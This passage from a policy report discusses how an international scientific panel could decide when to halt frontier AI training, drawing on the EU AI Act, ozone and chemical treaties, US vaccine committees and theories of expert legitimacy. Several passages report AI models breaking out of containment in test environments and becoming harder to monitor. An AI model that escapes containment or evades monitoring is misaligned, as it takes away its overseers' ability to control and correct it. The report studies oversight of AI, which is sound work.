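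| National AI institutes | Fast where they already test models | Good security, but they may not share results abroad | Lower if testing is compulsory, with more dependence on governments |
| Whistleblowers | Possibly immediate, but unpredictable | Hard to control | Lowest |

The panel would get the most evidence if it had a standing right of access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that METR was getting access similar to an employee's, but the company granted it voluntarily. Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can demand documents and access to general-purpose models. Access alone may not be enough. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that companies do not make standardised claims about risk that outsiders can cleanly verify. A halt agreement should therefore specify which records developers must send, in what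 form and how often.

A panel with its own testers would need less help from developers, but it may still rely on their data when it has to evaluate a model quickly. When METR (2026) evaluated Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release, it had ten business days to run its own tests. It relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, and Anthropic could edit the published summary. A panel with permanent staff could work faster and keep control of what it publishes, but it would also be a target for spies. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its access keys in March and probed its systems in May. It believes they reached no sensitive information, but a panel holding every developer's research secrets would attract more capable attackers.

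National institutes already have testers and secure buildings, and some might be able to examine military systems, which the UN panel may be unable to do. But few countries have the necessary expertise, and a government could withhold results that would halt its own developers. Even Britain, which has one of the leading institutes, has not settled whether testing should be compulsory. In September, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic invited to appear before Business Committee* (2026) listed as a possible question whether the law should require safety testing before release.

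Whistleblowers could tell the panel about evidence it did not know to request. Someone at OpenAI could have reported the escapes of late May about seven weeks before Hugging Face disclosed the break-in. One employee's account would rarely justify a halt, but it could justify demanding the relevant records that day. Employees who approach the panel would need legal protection. California's 2025 frontier AI law protects some employees who report catastrophic risks to state or federal authorities, but it would not cover reports to an international panel.

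The best arrangement would probably give the panel standing rights to evidence and a small permanent staff, and have national institutes repeat the most important tests. The rules should also set a consequence for withholding records. If the panel has to assume that missing records would have supported a finding that the trigger was met, developers will no longer be able to keep training by hiding them.

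## What does a finding change if the panel cannot enforce it?

A scientific panel can't shut down a data centre or fine a developer, so its ruling stops training only if someone else acts on it. Some findings are advice, which governments may ignore, as they may ignore the recommendations that follow a WHO emergency declaration. Others are referrals, which another body has to consider and answer. A few have default effect, meaning that they apply unless someone with authority overturns them. The difference matters most when nobody else does anything:

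| Link to action | Example | Result if nobody responds |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | Montreal Protocol assessment panels | The existing controls stay as they are |
| Referral | Stockholm Convention review committee, EU scientific panel on AI | Another body has neglected its duty, but no restriction follows |
| Default effect | US vaccine advisory committee | The finding applies, at least for some purposes |

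### Advice that governments followed

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, such as the CFCs once used in refrigerators and spray cans. It requires governments to reassess the limits at least every four years, after consulting expert panels that cannot change the limits themselves. One panel studies the ozone layer, another studies the effects of ozone loss on health and the environment, and a third studies the available technology and its cost.

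The scientific panel calculates when the ozone layer would recover under the current controls and under stricter ones. The technology panel, whose members include engineers from the affected industries, reports which uses of a chemical have a workable substitute and which still need an exemption. Negotiators can then see what an earlier deadline would achieve and whether companies could meet it.

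The original Montreal Protocol required rich countries only to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the 1990s. The first assessments, in 1989, showed that chlorine in the upper atmosphere would keep rising anyway. In 1990 governments agreed that rich countries would stop using CFCs by 2000, and in 1992, after another round of reports, they moved the date to 1996.

Governments could act this quickly because the treaty distinguishes adjustments from amendments. Controlling a new chemical takes an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. Tightening the limit on a listed chemical takes only an adjustment, which binds every party six months after formal notice. If governments can't reach consensus on an adjustment, they can pass it by a two-thirds majority that includes most of the developing countries voting and most of the other countries voting. A halt agreement could copy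 this procedure. If the panel found that AI was already dangerous when it sped up research by a factor of 1.5, governments could lower the trigger from a factor of two without negotiating a new treaty.

Other factors also made the advice easier to follow. DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, announced in March 1988 that it would phase them out, days after a group of scientists reported ozone loss over the northern hemisphere. The company expected to sell the substitutes. The treaty banned trade in the controlled chemicals with countries that stayed outside it, so joining was the easiest way to keep buying those chemicals. A fund paid for developing countries to convert their factories. Scientists could also check compliance by sampling the air. In 2018 they reported that emissions of one banned CFC were rising again. Other researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China, and the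 emissions soon fell.

It is therefore hard to tell how much the panels achieved alone. The IPCC's advice is also respected, but governments have done far less with it, and substitutes were much slower to arrive for the problem it addresses. A developer that stops training has no substitute to sell except the models it already has. The trade ban would be easier to reproduce because very few companies make the most advanced AI chips. Countries in a halt agreement could refuse to sell chips to those outside it, but this would work only if the main chip-producing countries joined.

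### A finding that governments must answer

The Stockholm Convention, adopted in 2001, restricts toxic chemicals that persist in the environment. Its review committee has 31 members, all experts whom governments choose, with a fixed number of seats for each region. When a country proposes a chemical, the committee first checks it against four criteria:

- It breaks down slowly, for example with a half-life of more than two months in water or six months in soil.
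- It builds up in living things, for example to more than 5,000 times its concentration in the surrounding water.
- It can travel far from its source, for example because its half-life in air is more than two days.
- There is evidence that it could harm people or the environment.

This comes closer to a determination than anything the IPCC writes, although the committee may accept other evidence in place of the numbers. If the chemical passes, members write a risk profile and then evaluate possible controls, which normally takes at least two more annual meetings. They must seek consensus, but as a last resort two-thirds of those voting can adopt a recommendation. The recommendation goes to a conference of all the member governments, which must consider it and can list the chemical by a three-quarters vote if consensus fails.

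The EU's 2007 proposal to list the pesticide endosulfan tested these rules. India, a major producer, disputed the evidence and objected to deciding by vote, but the committee voted anyway. In October 2010 it recommended a ban by 24 votes to none, with five abstentions. Governments listed endosulfan in April 2011, with temporary exemptions for certain crops and pests, and the listing took effect in October 2012, more than five years after the proposal. Short-chain chlorinated paraffins, a group of industrial chemicals, took eleven years from proposal to listing.

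A vote at both stages prevents one country from blocking a finding indefinitely. The Rotterdam Convention, a related treaty that requires exporters of listed chemicals to get the importing country's consent, instead lets governments list a chemical only by consensus. Its expert committee recommended listing chrysotile asbestos, but governments first failed to agree in 2006 and failed again in 2025. A halt agreement that referred the panel's ruling to governments would need a voting rule for the governments too.

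Even a vote to list a chemical under the Stockholm Convention doesn't bind every country. Some, including India, have reserved the right to accept each new listing separately, and the United States never ratified the convention. If governments had to confirm a ruling to halt training, they would need a deadline of days and a rule that training stays stopped if they miss it.

### The EU's qualified alert

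The EU has already given a panel of AI scientists a legal role in triggering action. Its AI Act regulates general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, and the AI Office, part of the EU's executive, the European Commission, enforces those rules. On 1 June 2026 the Commission appointed a panel of 60 experts to help the office (European Commission, *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026). The Commission says most of them work in universities, and they nominated Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh as chair. Bengio is a member of both this panel and the UN panel.

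The panel can send the AI Office a qualified alert, a formal warning about a particular model. To do so, it needs "reason to suspect" either that the model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, or that it meets the Act's conditions for "systemic risk". The alert must state the facts and the panel's reasons, and give a contact at the company. According to *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026), the Act presumes that a model has the capabilities for systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. The leading models are well above that threshold, so an alert about them on the second ground would add little to what the AI Office already knows.

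Suspicion is a much lower standard than a halt ruling would need. Under one set of assumptions, METR's evidence on Anthropic implied a 32% chance that AI had doubled the pace of research, which could give a panel reason to suspect a doubling. But a doubling would not be enough by itself, because the panel would still have to explain what risk the faster pace posed to the EU.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets out the procedure:

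1. Any members can start preparing an alert on their own initiative.
2. A simple majority of the panel, or 31 of the 60, must vote to send it.
3. The AI Office has two weeks to decide whether to take any measures.
4. If it decides against, it closes the alert.

The AI Office can delay the two-week deadline by asking the panel for more information, because the two weeks don't start until the office has a complete alert. The regulation also doesn't require the office to explain why it closed an alert, although the office must give reasons when it refuses the panel's request for a company's documents. A halt agreement should require published reasons in both cases, since officials who can close an alert without explanation risk little by ignoring it.

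If the AI Office takes up an alert, the Commission can demand documents from the developer, evaluate the model, and request safety measures. At the extreme, it can ask the company to restrict the model or withdraw it from the EU market. Companies that fail to comply risk fines of up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission is not required to take any of these steps.

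None of them is an order to stop training. The Act mainly governs models that companies put on the European market, and Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the amended law, includes an exemption for models developed and used solely for scientific research and development. A company might claim this exemption for a powerful model that it kept internal and used only to improve its successors, which is the kind of model most likely to meet the invented trigger.

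The panel would also have trouble seeing the evidence. To request a company's documents, a rapporteur (the member leading a task) needs the support of a third of the panel, or 20 members. The AI Office then takes up to two weeks to decide whether the request is necessary and proportionate, taking trade secrets into account. Only the rapporteur and the contributors, normally three people in all, may see any documents obtained. At least 28 of the 31 votes needed for an alert would therefore normally come from members who had not read the confidential evidence. That may be acceptable for a warning, but a developer ordered to halt could fairly object that most of the voters had not seen its records.

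### Has the EU panel issued an alert?

Bertuzzi (2025) reported that the Commission planned to rely on the panel's alerts to monitor AI models during the twelve months before its full investigative powers began in August 2026. But the Commission did not appoint the panel until June 2026, so no one could send alerts for the first ten of those months.

The Hugging Face breach became public six weeks after the panel was appointed. OpenAI also reported the incident to the AI Office, according to *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (2026), by Herbosch and Hannes Bastians. Herbosch, who sits on the panel, argued that the Act covered this incident but might not cover future ones. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) also questioned whether the law applies to models that escape from a test environment.

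According to Stan (2026), *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, the Commission gained the power to demand access to frontier models on 2 August, with an evaluation unit of 36 people. The panel held a special meeting on loss-of-control incidents on 9 October, 85 days after Hugging Face disclosed the breach. By then, the UN panel had published its brief and METR had published its investigation.

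After that meeting, the panel contributed questions to the AI Office's formal information requests to OpenAI and Anthropic. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, the companies had to list every case in which a model broke out of containment, say whether each one affected the EU, and explain what they had changed since. The Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

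That account of the panel's meeting on 23 November mentions no qualified alert, and there was no public sign of one by the end of the month. An unpublished alert is possible, because the Commission can withhold the panel's opinions to protect trade secrets. But the AI Office did not need an alert to question the companies, since it can open an inquiry itself. The alert procedure would matter more if the office were reluctant to investigate, because 31 experts could then force it to make a decision, though they could not control what it decided.

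So far the panel has influenced the EU's questions, but the Commission still controls the response. Uuk, whose newsletter the Future of Life Institute publishes, described an open letter in which three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers urged the EU to follow its questions with the whole range of enforcement, from evaluations to fines and removal from the market. They also wanted it to build the capacity to check what companies declare about their own models. The EU has 36 evaluators, who could hardly check all of those declarations now.

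### A committee whose votes have legal effect

The Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices recommends which vaccines Americans should receive and when. The director of the U.S. Centers for Disease Control and Prevention decides whether to adopt the committee's recommendations and has nearly always adopted them. In a rare exception in September 2021, then-director Rochelle Walensky recommended COVID-19 boosters for people in high-risk jobs after the committee had voted against doing so.

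Other laws give the recommendations practical force. Most private health insurers must cover the recommended vaccines without charging the patient. The committee's own votes determine which vaccines a federal programme offers free to about half of American children. Many states also wrote the recommendations into their laws, for instance to decide which vaccines pharmacists could give.

On 9 June 2025 Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the US health secretary and a longtime critic of vaccines, dismissed all 17 members of the federal vaccine advisory committee. He accused the committee of persistent conflicts of interest and called it a rubber stamp for vaccines. Two days later he named eight replacements, several of whom had criticised vaccines or COVID-19 policy. One withdrew before the first meeting. Senator Bill Cassidy, a doctor whose vote helped confirm Kennedy, had said before the dismissals that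 Kennedy promised to maintain the committee without changes, but that promise was not legally binding.

The new members inherited the old committee's legal powers. In September 2025 they voted that children under four should get separate injections rather than a combined vaccine for measles, mumps, rubella and chickenpox. They also voted to keep the combined vaccine in the free vaccine programme for that age group, but reversed that vote the next day. In December they voted 8 to 3 to stop recommending a hepatitis B vaccine at birth for every baby, leaving the choice to parents and doctors when the mother has tested negative. The CDC adopted the change 11 days later.

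Susan Monarez, who as CDC director could have overturned such votes, was gone by then. The administration had fired her in August 2025, after less than a month in the job. She told a Senate committee that Kennedy had demanded she commit in advance to approving the vaccine panel's recommendations. Kennedy denied this. The power to overturn a finding is a weak safeguard if the same politician can replace both the experts and the person who reviews their work.

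In January 2026 the CDC cut the number of diseases for which it recommended vaccinating all children from 17 to 11, without a vote even by the administration's own committee. In March a federal judge suspended those cuts, along with most of the new appointments and the votes the reconstituted committee had taken.

Many states and doctors had already stopped following ACIP. The American Academy of Pediatrics published its own vaccine schedule, groups of states began issuing joint recommendations, and some states changed their laws so that coverage no longer depended on ACIP. The main health insurers' association promised that, until the end of 2026, its members would keep covering every vaccine recommended as of 1 September 2025. This protected many patients, but the country no longer had a single schedule that everyone accepted.

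The same could happen to a halt panel. If the law gave its rulings automatic effect, a government that wanted its developers to keep training could replace the panel's members instead of repealing the law, then wait for the new members to rule that the trigger had not been met. Other countries would then have to decide whether to trust that ruling or set up panels of their own.

The EU's panel has somewhat better protection. The Commission can dismiss members who no longer meet its rules on independence and confidentiality, but the regulation gives it no power to remove them for an unwelcome finding. However, their terms last only two years, and the Commission decides whether to renew them. Longer, staggered terms with no renewal would make it harder for any one government to replace a majority.

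### Do governments fight harder over panels that bind them?

Governments probably care more about who sits on a panel when its findings bind them. The strongest evidence comes from the World Trade Organization (WTO), where rulings by the seven-judge Appellate Body took effect unless every member country agreed to reject them. The winning side had no reason to agree, so this almost never happened. The United States thought the judges had exceeded their powers, and from 2017 it blocked all new appointments, which required consensus. By December 2019, this had left the body with too few judges to hear an appeal, though the United States had not overturned any of its rulings.

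Yet governments have also fought over seats on panels that bind nobody. In 2002 the United States helped to remove Robert Watson, an outspoken atmospheric chemist, as chair of the IPCC after ExxonMobil asked the White House whether he could be replaced. In January 2025 the US Environmental Protection Agency dismissed all the members of two scientific committees that could only advise it. The United States also voted against appointing the members of the UN panel on AI, which can't bind anyone either. ACIP's votes, by contrast, have carried legal force since the 1990s, but no health secretary cleared out the committee until 2025.

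These cases were not chosen systematically, but they suggest that legal force only partly explains why governments fight over seats. Governments also seem to do so when they expect to dislike the findings, can easily remove or block members, and have no better way to change the outcome. Under the Stockholm Convention, a government that loses a vote in the review committee can still ask the conference for an exemption or decline to accept the listing. These options weaken the controls, but they also make the committee's membership matter less. IARC's critics couldn't choose its experts, so they targeted its funding instead.

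If a halt ruling took effect automatically, governments would have a strong reason to fight over seats on the panel. Letting a large majority of governments lift a halt by public vote could reduce that pressure, because a government with a strong objection could contest the ruling instead of the panel's membership. The halt would have to stay in force until they voted, and the country whose developer had stopped should not be able to lift it alone.

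The agreement should also prevent governments from disabling the panel by leaving its seats empty. Members could stay in office until their successors arrive, and a reserve list, like the one the Commission keeps for its AI panel, could fill vacancies automatically. The WTO had no such rule. Without one, governments could easily prevent a halt, because training continues until the panel rules that a trigger has been met.

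## Is it legitimate for unelected scientists to decide a halt?

A panel that can halt AI training has power over developers and over everyone their systems would have helped or harmed. In *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions*, Buchanan and Keohane call an institution legitimate in the normative sense if it has the right to rule, and in the sociological sense if people widely believe that it does. A halt panel could have the right to rule and still face a public that rejects it, or it could be widely trusted without having that right.

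### The case for delegation

Whether AI has made research 1.85 or 2 times faster is a question of fact, and few legislators could answer it even if they could read the developer's confidential records. The same is true of many questions that governments already leave to specialist agencies. The benefits of delegating such technical decisions disappear if legislators or courts intervene too much, according to *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* (2025), which draws on administrative law.

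Elected bodies are also slow. While a parliament debated whether the trigger had been met, the developer would keep training and could lobby every member. Companies lobby scientists too, as Monsanto's campaign against IARC showed, but scientists don't need political donations or votes.

The best argument for letting unelected experts decide is that people are more likely to believe their promises. Economists developed this argument for central banks. A government may promise low inflation, but before an election it gains from cutting interest rates, because growth comes first and higher prices later. Businesses expect this and raise prices in advance, and workers demand higher wages, so the country gets the inflation without much of the growth. An independent central bank is more credible because it has no election to win.

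A government that has promised to halt AI training faces a similar temptation when its own developer meets the trigger, because that is when the developer looks most valuable. Suppose two countries each have a leading developer. A country gains 3 units if its developer continues past the trigger, but each developer that continues costs both countries 2 units in added danger. The first country's results are:

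| | Second country halts | Second country continues |
|---|---|---|
| First country halts | 0 | −2 |
| First country continues | 1 | −1 |

Each country does better by continuing, whatever the other does, so both continue and end up at −1, although each would have preferred that both halt. If a halt follows automatically from the ruling of a panel that neither country controls, neither government makes that choice when the temptation to continue is greatest. Either could still refuse to enforce the halt, but only by openly breaking the agreement. Neither country would have to trust what the other says about its own developer, either.

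Politicians sometimes give up power willingly. In Mercatus Center's *Paul Tucker on Central Bank Independence and Unelected Power*, Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, suggests that a left-wing government made the bank independent to protect itself from the political damage of mismanaging interest rates. By the same logic, an independent halt panel may most benefit the government whose promises its rivals trust least.

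### Paul Tucker's seven tests

Tucker's *Unelected Power* (2018) set out seven conditions for handing a policy to an agency that politicians cannot direct from day to day. *Making Unelected Power Legitimate*, a post on the economics blog Money and Banking, reprints them and explains that he considers them necessary and sufficient. Tucker does not count expertise as a ground for independence, because experts can advise elected officials, who then decide. The difficulty of measuring the pace of research would therefore not justify giving a panel the final decision.

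| Tucker's test | A panel ruling on the invented trigger |
|---|---|
| The goal can be specified | Passes if the agreement defines "pace" and the baseline |
| Society's preferences are reasonably stable and concern a major social cost | Passes on cost, uncertain on stability |
| Governments have trouble committing credibly to the policy | Passes |
| The policy's instruments should work, and outside experts can judge them | Doubtful |
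| The agency makes no big choices about distribution or values, and does not shift political power | Fails unless elected bodies make those choices first |
| The legislature can oversee the agency and the policy | Fails at present |
| Society can give officials the esteem that binds them to the goal | Probably passes |

Public preferences about AI may soon change, because most people are still finding out how it affects their work and lives. Scientists care about their reputations, which should help keep them to the panel's goal. But those reputations depend heavily on what colleagues think, and in AI many colleagues work for developers or campaign for a pause.

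Halting training is far less proven than raising interest rates. Lifland estimated that Anthropic's six-week delay gained two or three days, but that was one company stopping one activity, and nobody has tried a general halt. Outside experts could judge whether a halt was working, though many of the best qualified are paid by developers.

Central banks also move money between groups, such as from borrowers to savers, but usually in small steps that they can soon reverse. A halt would fall on a few companies all at once. Depending on which activities stopped, it might lock in the leader's advantage or let competitors catch up, and either outcome could shift power between countries. Tucker would not let an unelected agency impose ruinous fines, and a long halt could ruin a small developer too.

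A halt panel would be harder to check than a central bank, whose promises anyone can compare with the published inflation rate. Money and Banking describes the same difficulty at the US Federal Reserve, whose work on preventing financial crises is harder to monitor than its interest-rate policy, partly because it relies on firms' confidential information. Anthropic's refusal to show a British parliamentary committee METR's full report suggests that legislators would also struggle to oversee a halt panel. An international panel would have no legislature above it.

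If every test is necessary, these failures rule out a panel with the final word. They do not rule out a panel that elected politicians can overrule. Tucker's design rules allow such overrides if the law explicitly provides for them and politicians use them openly. He also wants "dual key" appointments, so that no single politician can fill a committee with allies. In a disaster that the law did not foresee, he would let only elected politicians extend an agency's powers. Under that rule, a panel that discovered a danger outside the agreed trigger could warn governments but not halt training on its own authority.

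### Knowledge and the right to rule

Even a panel that never got the facts wrong would need another basis for its power. In *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, the philosopher David Estlund calls the inference from knowing better to having authority the "expert/boss fallacy". His reply to anyone who makes it is "You might be correct. But what makes you boss?" A doctor may be right that a patient should stop smoking, but still has no right to confiscate the cigarettes.

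Estlund accepts that some people know better than others what should be done. But he argues that forcing people to obey requires a justification they could reasonably accept, and they can reasonably doubt who the experts are or suspect that expertise comes with a bias. This suspicion is easy to understand in AI, because many experts entered the field after AI had excited or frightened them.

The philosopher Jason Brennan, who defends rule by the well-informed, denies that he commits this fallacy. *Epistocracy and the Anti-Authority Tenet*, a blog post on his work, quotes his reply to Estlund, in which he argues that incompetence can disqualify people from holding power over others, not that expertise entitles anyone to it. This is a reason to keep halt rulings away from people who can't follow the evidence, but it does not establish that a panel of scientists should make them instead of a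 court or a regulator with good advisers.

*Authority and Expertise* argues that experts have authority only where they make up for a failing in the people who must obey, and only if obeying does not expose those people to much the same failing. A halt panel would mainly give orders to developers, whose obvious failing as judges of their own models is that they have a stake in the answer. The panel would correct this only if its members had no similar stake, so the disputed ties of the UN panel's members affect whether such a body could claim authority.

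### Values, blind spots and who pays

The political theorist Zeynep Pamuk doubts that scientists can be neutral referees. Her book *Politics and Expertise* (2021) starts from the view that scientific knowledge is tentative and uncertain, and that scientists' values affect how much evidence they think is enough. In a 2022 summary of the book, also titled *Politics and expertise*, she argues that attention to how scientists communicate their advice can solve only part of the problem. Panel members who trained in the same few places may also share blind spots that a vote among them would not reveal.

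Much of the case for delegation rests on the failings of politicians. Pamuk grants these failings for the sake of argument, but says in Democracy Paradox's *How to Use Science in a Democracy* (2021) that "we should resist idealizing science and scientists at the same time". Experts can also limit the options before politicians choose. Oxford Political Review's *Zeynep Pamuk on Politics and Expertise* (2024) concluded that unelected experts had limited the scope of democratic decision-making in the response to COVID-19.

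Experts sometimes refuse to decide. In 1801 the French government asked a committee of engineers to choose between two tunnel projects for the Saint-Quentin Canal. Until then, inspectors had heard technical reports and made such decisions themselves. *Judging the Science*, a review of Pamuk's book in Issues in Science and Technology, describes the 1801 request as the first attempt to get a decision directly from a panel of experts convened for the purpose. The engineers decided they weren't qualified to choose and issued conflicting majority and minority opinions, which enraged Napoleon. Under a simple halt trigger, training would continue if the panel declined to decide.

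Pamuk's remedy is a "science court", an idea from the 1960s, according to Undark's *Zeynep Pamuk on the Case for Creating Science Courts* (2022). In her version, experts argue opposing sides before a jury of ordinary citizens. Such a jury could help choose a halt trigger, since that can be done over months and with little confidential information. It would be poorly suited to deciding within days, from a developer's confidential records, whether a trigger has been met.

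Deciding whether to halt AI development requires value judgments as well as scientific knowledge. In Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a survey of 2,000 American adults, 83% considered curing diseases a good reason to develop AI that matches human experts, while 64% considered the danger of AI pursuing its goals in harmful ways a good reason not to. At least 47% must therefore have held both views. If a halt delayed a cure by a year, patients would die that year so that other people could be safer, and measuring the pace of research can't show whether that is fair. Continuing to train isn't neutral either, because it imposes danger on people who never agreed to it. Scientists have no special training in weighing these losses.

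### Sharing the decision

The American philosopher Thomas Christiano would divide the work between citizens and experts. He thinks every citizen should have an equal say in choosing society's overall aims. He leaves the choice of means mostly to specialists and politicians, because choosing the best means would require citizens to become experts in several sciences. *Democratic Justice, Argumentative Dialogue, And Political Legitimacy* (1998) summarises this view, and Christiano develops it in *Rational deliberation among experts and citizens* (2012).

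For a halt, citizens would decide through their representatives how much danger to tolerate and what to give up to avoid it. The panel could then rule on whether the trigger had been met, and could perhaps even choose the trigger, since a doubling of the pace of research matters only as a sign of danger. But the choice of trigger also affects how much is given up. Triggers of 1.5 and 2 times the earlier pace might both serve the aim of safety, yet the lower one would stop more companies sooner, and citizens who had voted only for "safety" would not have agreed to that. Christiano's division between aims and means therefore works best if elected representatives approve the trigger as well as the aim.

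The American political scientist Roger Pielke would give a panel much less power. His ideal adviser is the "honest broker", who sets out the options and leaves the choice to others. Adler (2007) explains in *Devaluing Science* that the aim is to make sure decision-makers understand the likely consequences. An honest broker could tell governments what triggers of 1.5, 2 and 3 would probably do, but could not order a halt.

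A panel ruling on an agreed trigger is closer to Pielke's "science arbiter", who answers decision-makers' factual questions. An arbiter works well when people want the same thing and the facts are fairly clear. If a tornado is coming, everyone in the building wants to survive, so a forecaster who knows its path can settle what they should do. But a halt panel would often face both disputed aims and uncertain facts.

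Pielke, in *Making sense of science in policy and politics*, also warns against the "stealth issue advocate", who disguises advocacy as science. A panel member who raised an estimate from 1.9 to 2.0 because a halt seemed wise would be a clear example. According to *Can Science Policy Advice Be Disinterested?* in Issues in Science and Technology, Pielke has accused even the IPCC of stealth advocacy.

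Buchanan and Keohane's standards would permit the most powerful panel. Buchanan and Keohane think it is unrealistic to demand that global institutions be as democratic as states, but they also think the legal consent of governments is not enough. They say an institution should respect basic human rights, do better than the feasible alternatives and follow its own stated goals and procedures. It also needs the continuing consent of democratic states, and outsiders must be able to get enough information to challenge it.

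A halt panel that met these standards could issue binding rulings. It would only have to be better than the alternatives, such as letting developers judge themselves. Secrecy would be a problem, because outsiders can't challenge reasons that a developer has redacted. Consent would be another, because a panel that halted American companies without American consent would not meet the standards. The standards give less weight to the consent of undemocratic governments such as China's, though a halt could hardly work without it.

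### Finding facts and making decisions

Many people would answer these objections by saying that scientists should find the facts and politicians should decide. The US Supreme Court endorsed a version of this in *Kennedy v. Braidwood Management, Inc.* (June 2025). The case concerned the Preventive Services Task Force, a group of 16 volunteer experts who grade services such as cancer screening. Their grades were only advice until 2010, when the Affordable Care Act required most health insurers to cover any service graded A or B at no cost to the patient. By 2025 the requirement applied to more than 40 services. Braidwood, a company that objected to some of this coverage, argued that people with so much power had to be nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate.

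The court voted six to three to uphold the existing appointments because the health secretary supervises the experts. The secretary can dismiss them at will and has at least a year to block a recommendation before insurers must follow it. The law calls the Task Force "independent", but the majority read this mainly as independence from the universities, hospitals and professional associations that its members come from. Justice Kavanaugh's opinion describes an impartial decision by experts, followed by a "transparent decision for which a politically accountable officer must take responsibility". The dissenters did not treat expertise as enough either, and thought the members needed Senate confirmation because Congress had never given the secretary the power to appoint them.

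The case shows why it is hard to separate findings from decisions. The Task Force graded medical evidence both before and after 2010, and only the consequences of its grades changed. Yet both parties agreed that its members had come to exercise significant government authority. By the same reasoning, a halt panel would gain that kind of authority once its findings automatically stopped training, even if its members' scientific work stayed the same.

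The judgment concerns appointments under the US Constitution, so it does not settle what would be legitimate for an international panel. It also relies on political supervision, which can go badly wrong. Eighteen days before the judgment, the same health secretary had dismissed the entire federal vaccine advisory committee.

Defenders of an automatic halt can reply that politicians still make the decision, but in advance, when they set the trigger, the required probability and the consequence. Criminal law sometimes works like this, with legislators fixing a penalty and a jury finding the facts. The reply is convincing if the terms are precise and the politicians approved them recently, but it becomes less convincing with time. A parliament that approved a trigger in 2027 might not have wanted it to apply during a pandemic in 2030, when the halted developer was helping to design a vaccine.

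Fact-finders may distort the facts if they dislike the consequences. In eighteenth-century England, stealing goods worth 40 shillings from a house could carry the death penalty, and juries often valued much more expensive goods at 39 shillings. A halt panel that reported a speed-up of 1.95, just below the trigger, to spare an industry would be doing much the same. Most people now admire those jurors, which complicates the argument that a panel should ignore the consequences of its ruling.

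An automatic halt also makes it less clear who is responsible. Politicians could say that the scientists had stopped training, and the scientists could say that they had only applied the politicians' rule. If politicians instead decided after each finding, voters would know whom to blame, but the promise to halt would be much weaker, and both countries in the earlier example would go back to training.

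A reasonable compromise is for the panel's ruling to stop training immediately, and for elected governments to hold a public vote by a fixed date on whether to lift the halt. The panel's claim to decide is strongest in the first days, when delay is most dangerous and a mistaken halt does the least harm. A halt that lasts a year can reshape an industry, so elected politicians should have to answer for it.

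Courts could not replace that vote. Judges often lack the background to re-examine a technical decision, so American courts use "hard look" review to check that an agency reasoned properly and followed its procedures. Such review would protect a developer from a careless ruling, but as Tucker wrote in The Regulatory Review's *Reining in Technocracy to Increase Democratic Legitimacy*, the judiciary cannot supply democratic support if independent regulators lack it.

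*Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) recommends making AI rules in institutions that the public already accepts as authoritative. Parliaments should therefore debate and pass the halt trigger themselves, not just accept a number that officials negotiated abroad. They should also vote on it again every year or two, so that it does not rest on the consent of voters who had seen only much weaker AI.

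### Whom the public trusts to decide

Surveys can measure whether people would accept a panel's authority, but not whether the panel should have it. The most direct evidence is the Bryson Gillette survey, in which respondents most often chose international scientific organisations to determine whether and how to develop advanced AI, with national government agencies close behind. About half favoured scientific organisations of some kind, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025).

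This result needs some caution because the institute that published it campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, and respondents read about the benefits and risks of advanced AI before they answered. The half who favoured scientists also includes people who chose either of two separate options, international or independent organisations. Respondents who knew least about what AI can do most often chose the technology companies. One in five of all respondents trusted nobody for guidance on AI safety.

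A Fox News poll of 1,001 registered voters two months later had very different results. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports that 28% wanted the technology industry to oversee AI, 26% state governments, 24% Congress and 11% the president. The reported answers did not include scientists, so the poll can't show how much support they would have had, but no elected body had the support of even a third of voters.

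By September 2026, 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, according to Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In the same poll, 86% supported making developers meet independent safety standards even if this slowed AI down. A 2025 Gallup survey cited by Public Citizen found that 72% wanted independent experts to test AI products. But people can want experts to set standards and run tests without wanting them to order a halt.

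Most Americans trust scientists, but Democrats trust them more than Republicans do. Kikuchi (2026), in *Americans’ confidence in scientists*, reports that 77% of Americans were at least fairly confident that scientists act in the public's interest, down from 87% in April 2020. The figure was 90% among Democrats and 65% among Republicans. University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026) also found a partisan gap in trust in scientists, although views on AI itself were not polarised. Giving scientists the power to halt training could therefore make AI a more partisan issue.

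Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, showed 14,239 people in seven countries pairs of invented regulatory proposals. The proposals differed in their aims, in whether governments or companies were in charge, and in whether the rules were national or international. This is a sound way to measure which trade-offs people will accept, but none of the proposals put scientists in charge, and they concerned AI in workplaces, policing and war, not the training of frontier models.

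On average, people were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal that put safety before innovation. Their preferences for government over company control and for international over national rules were about a quarter as strong. Chinese respondents preferred national rules, and Americans had no clear preference between national and international ones. An international halt panel would therefore start with the least public support in China and the United States, whose developers it would most need to stop.

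Even campaigners for a ban on superintelligence do not want scientists to decide alone. The statement that the Future of Life Institute promoted in October 2025 would keep the ban until there was "strong public buy-in" as well as broad scientific consensus that superintelligence would be safe and controllable.
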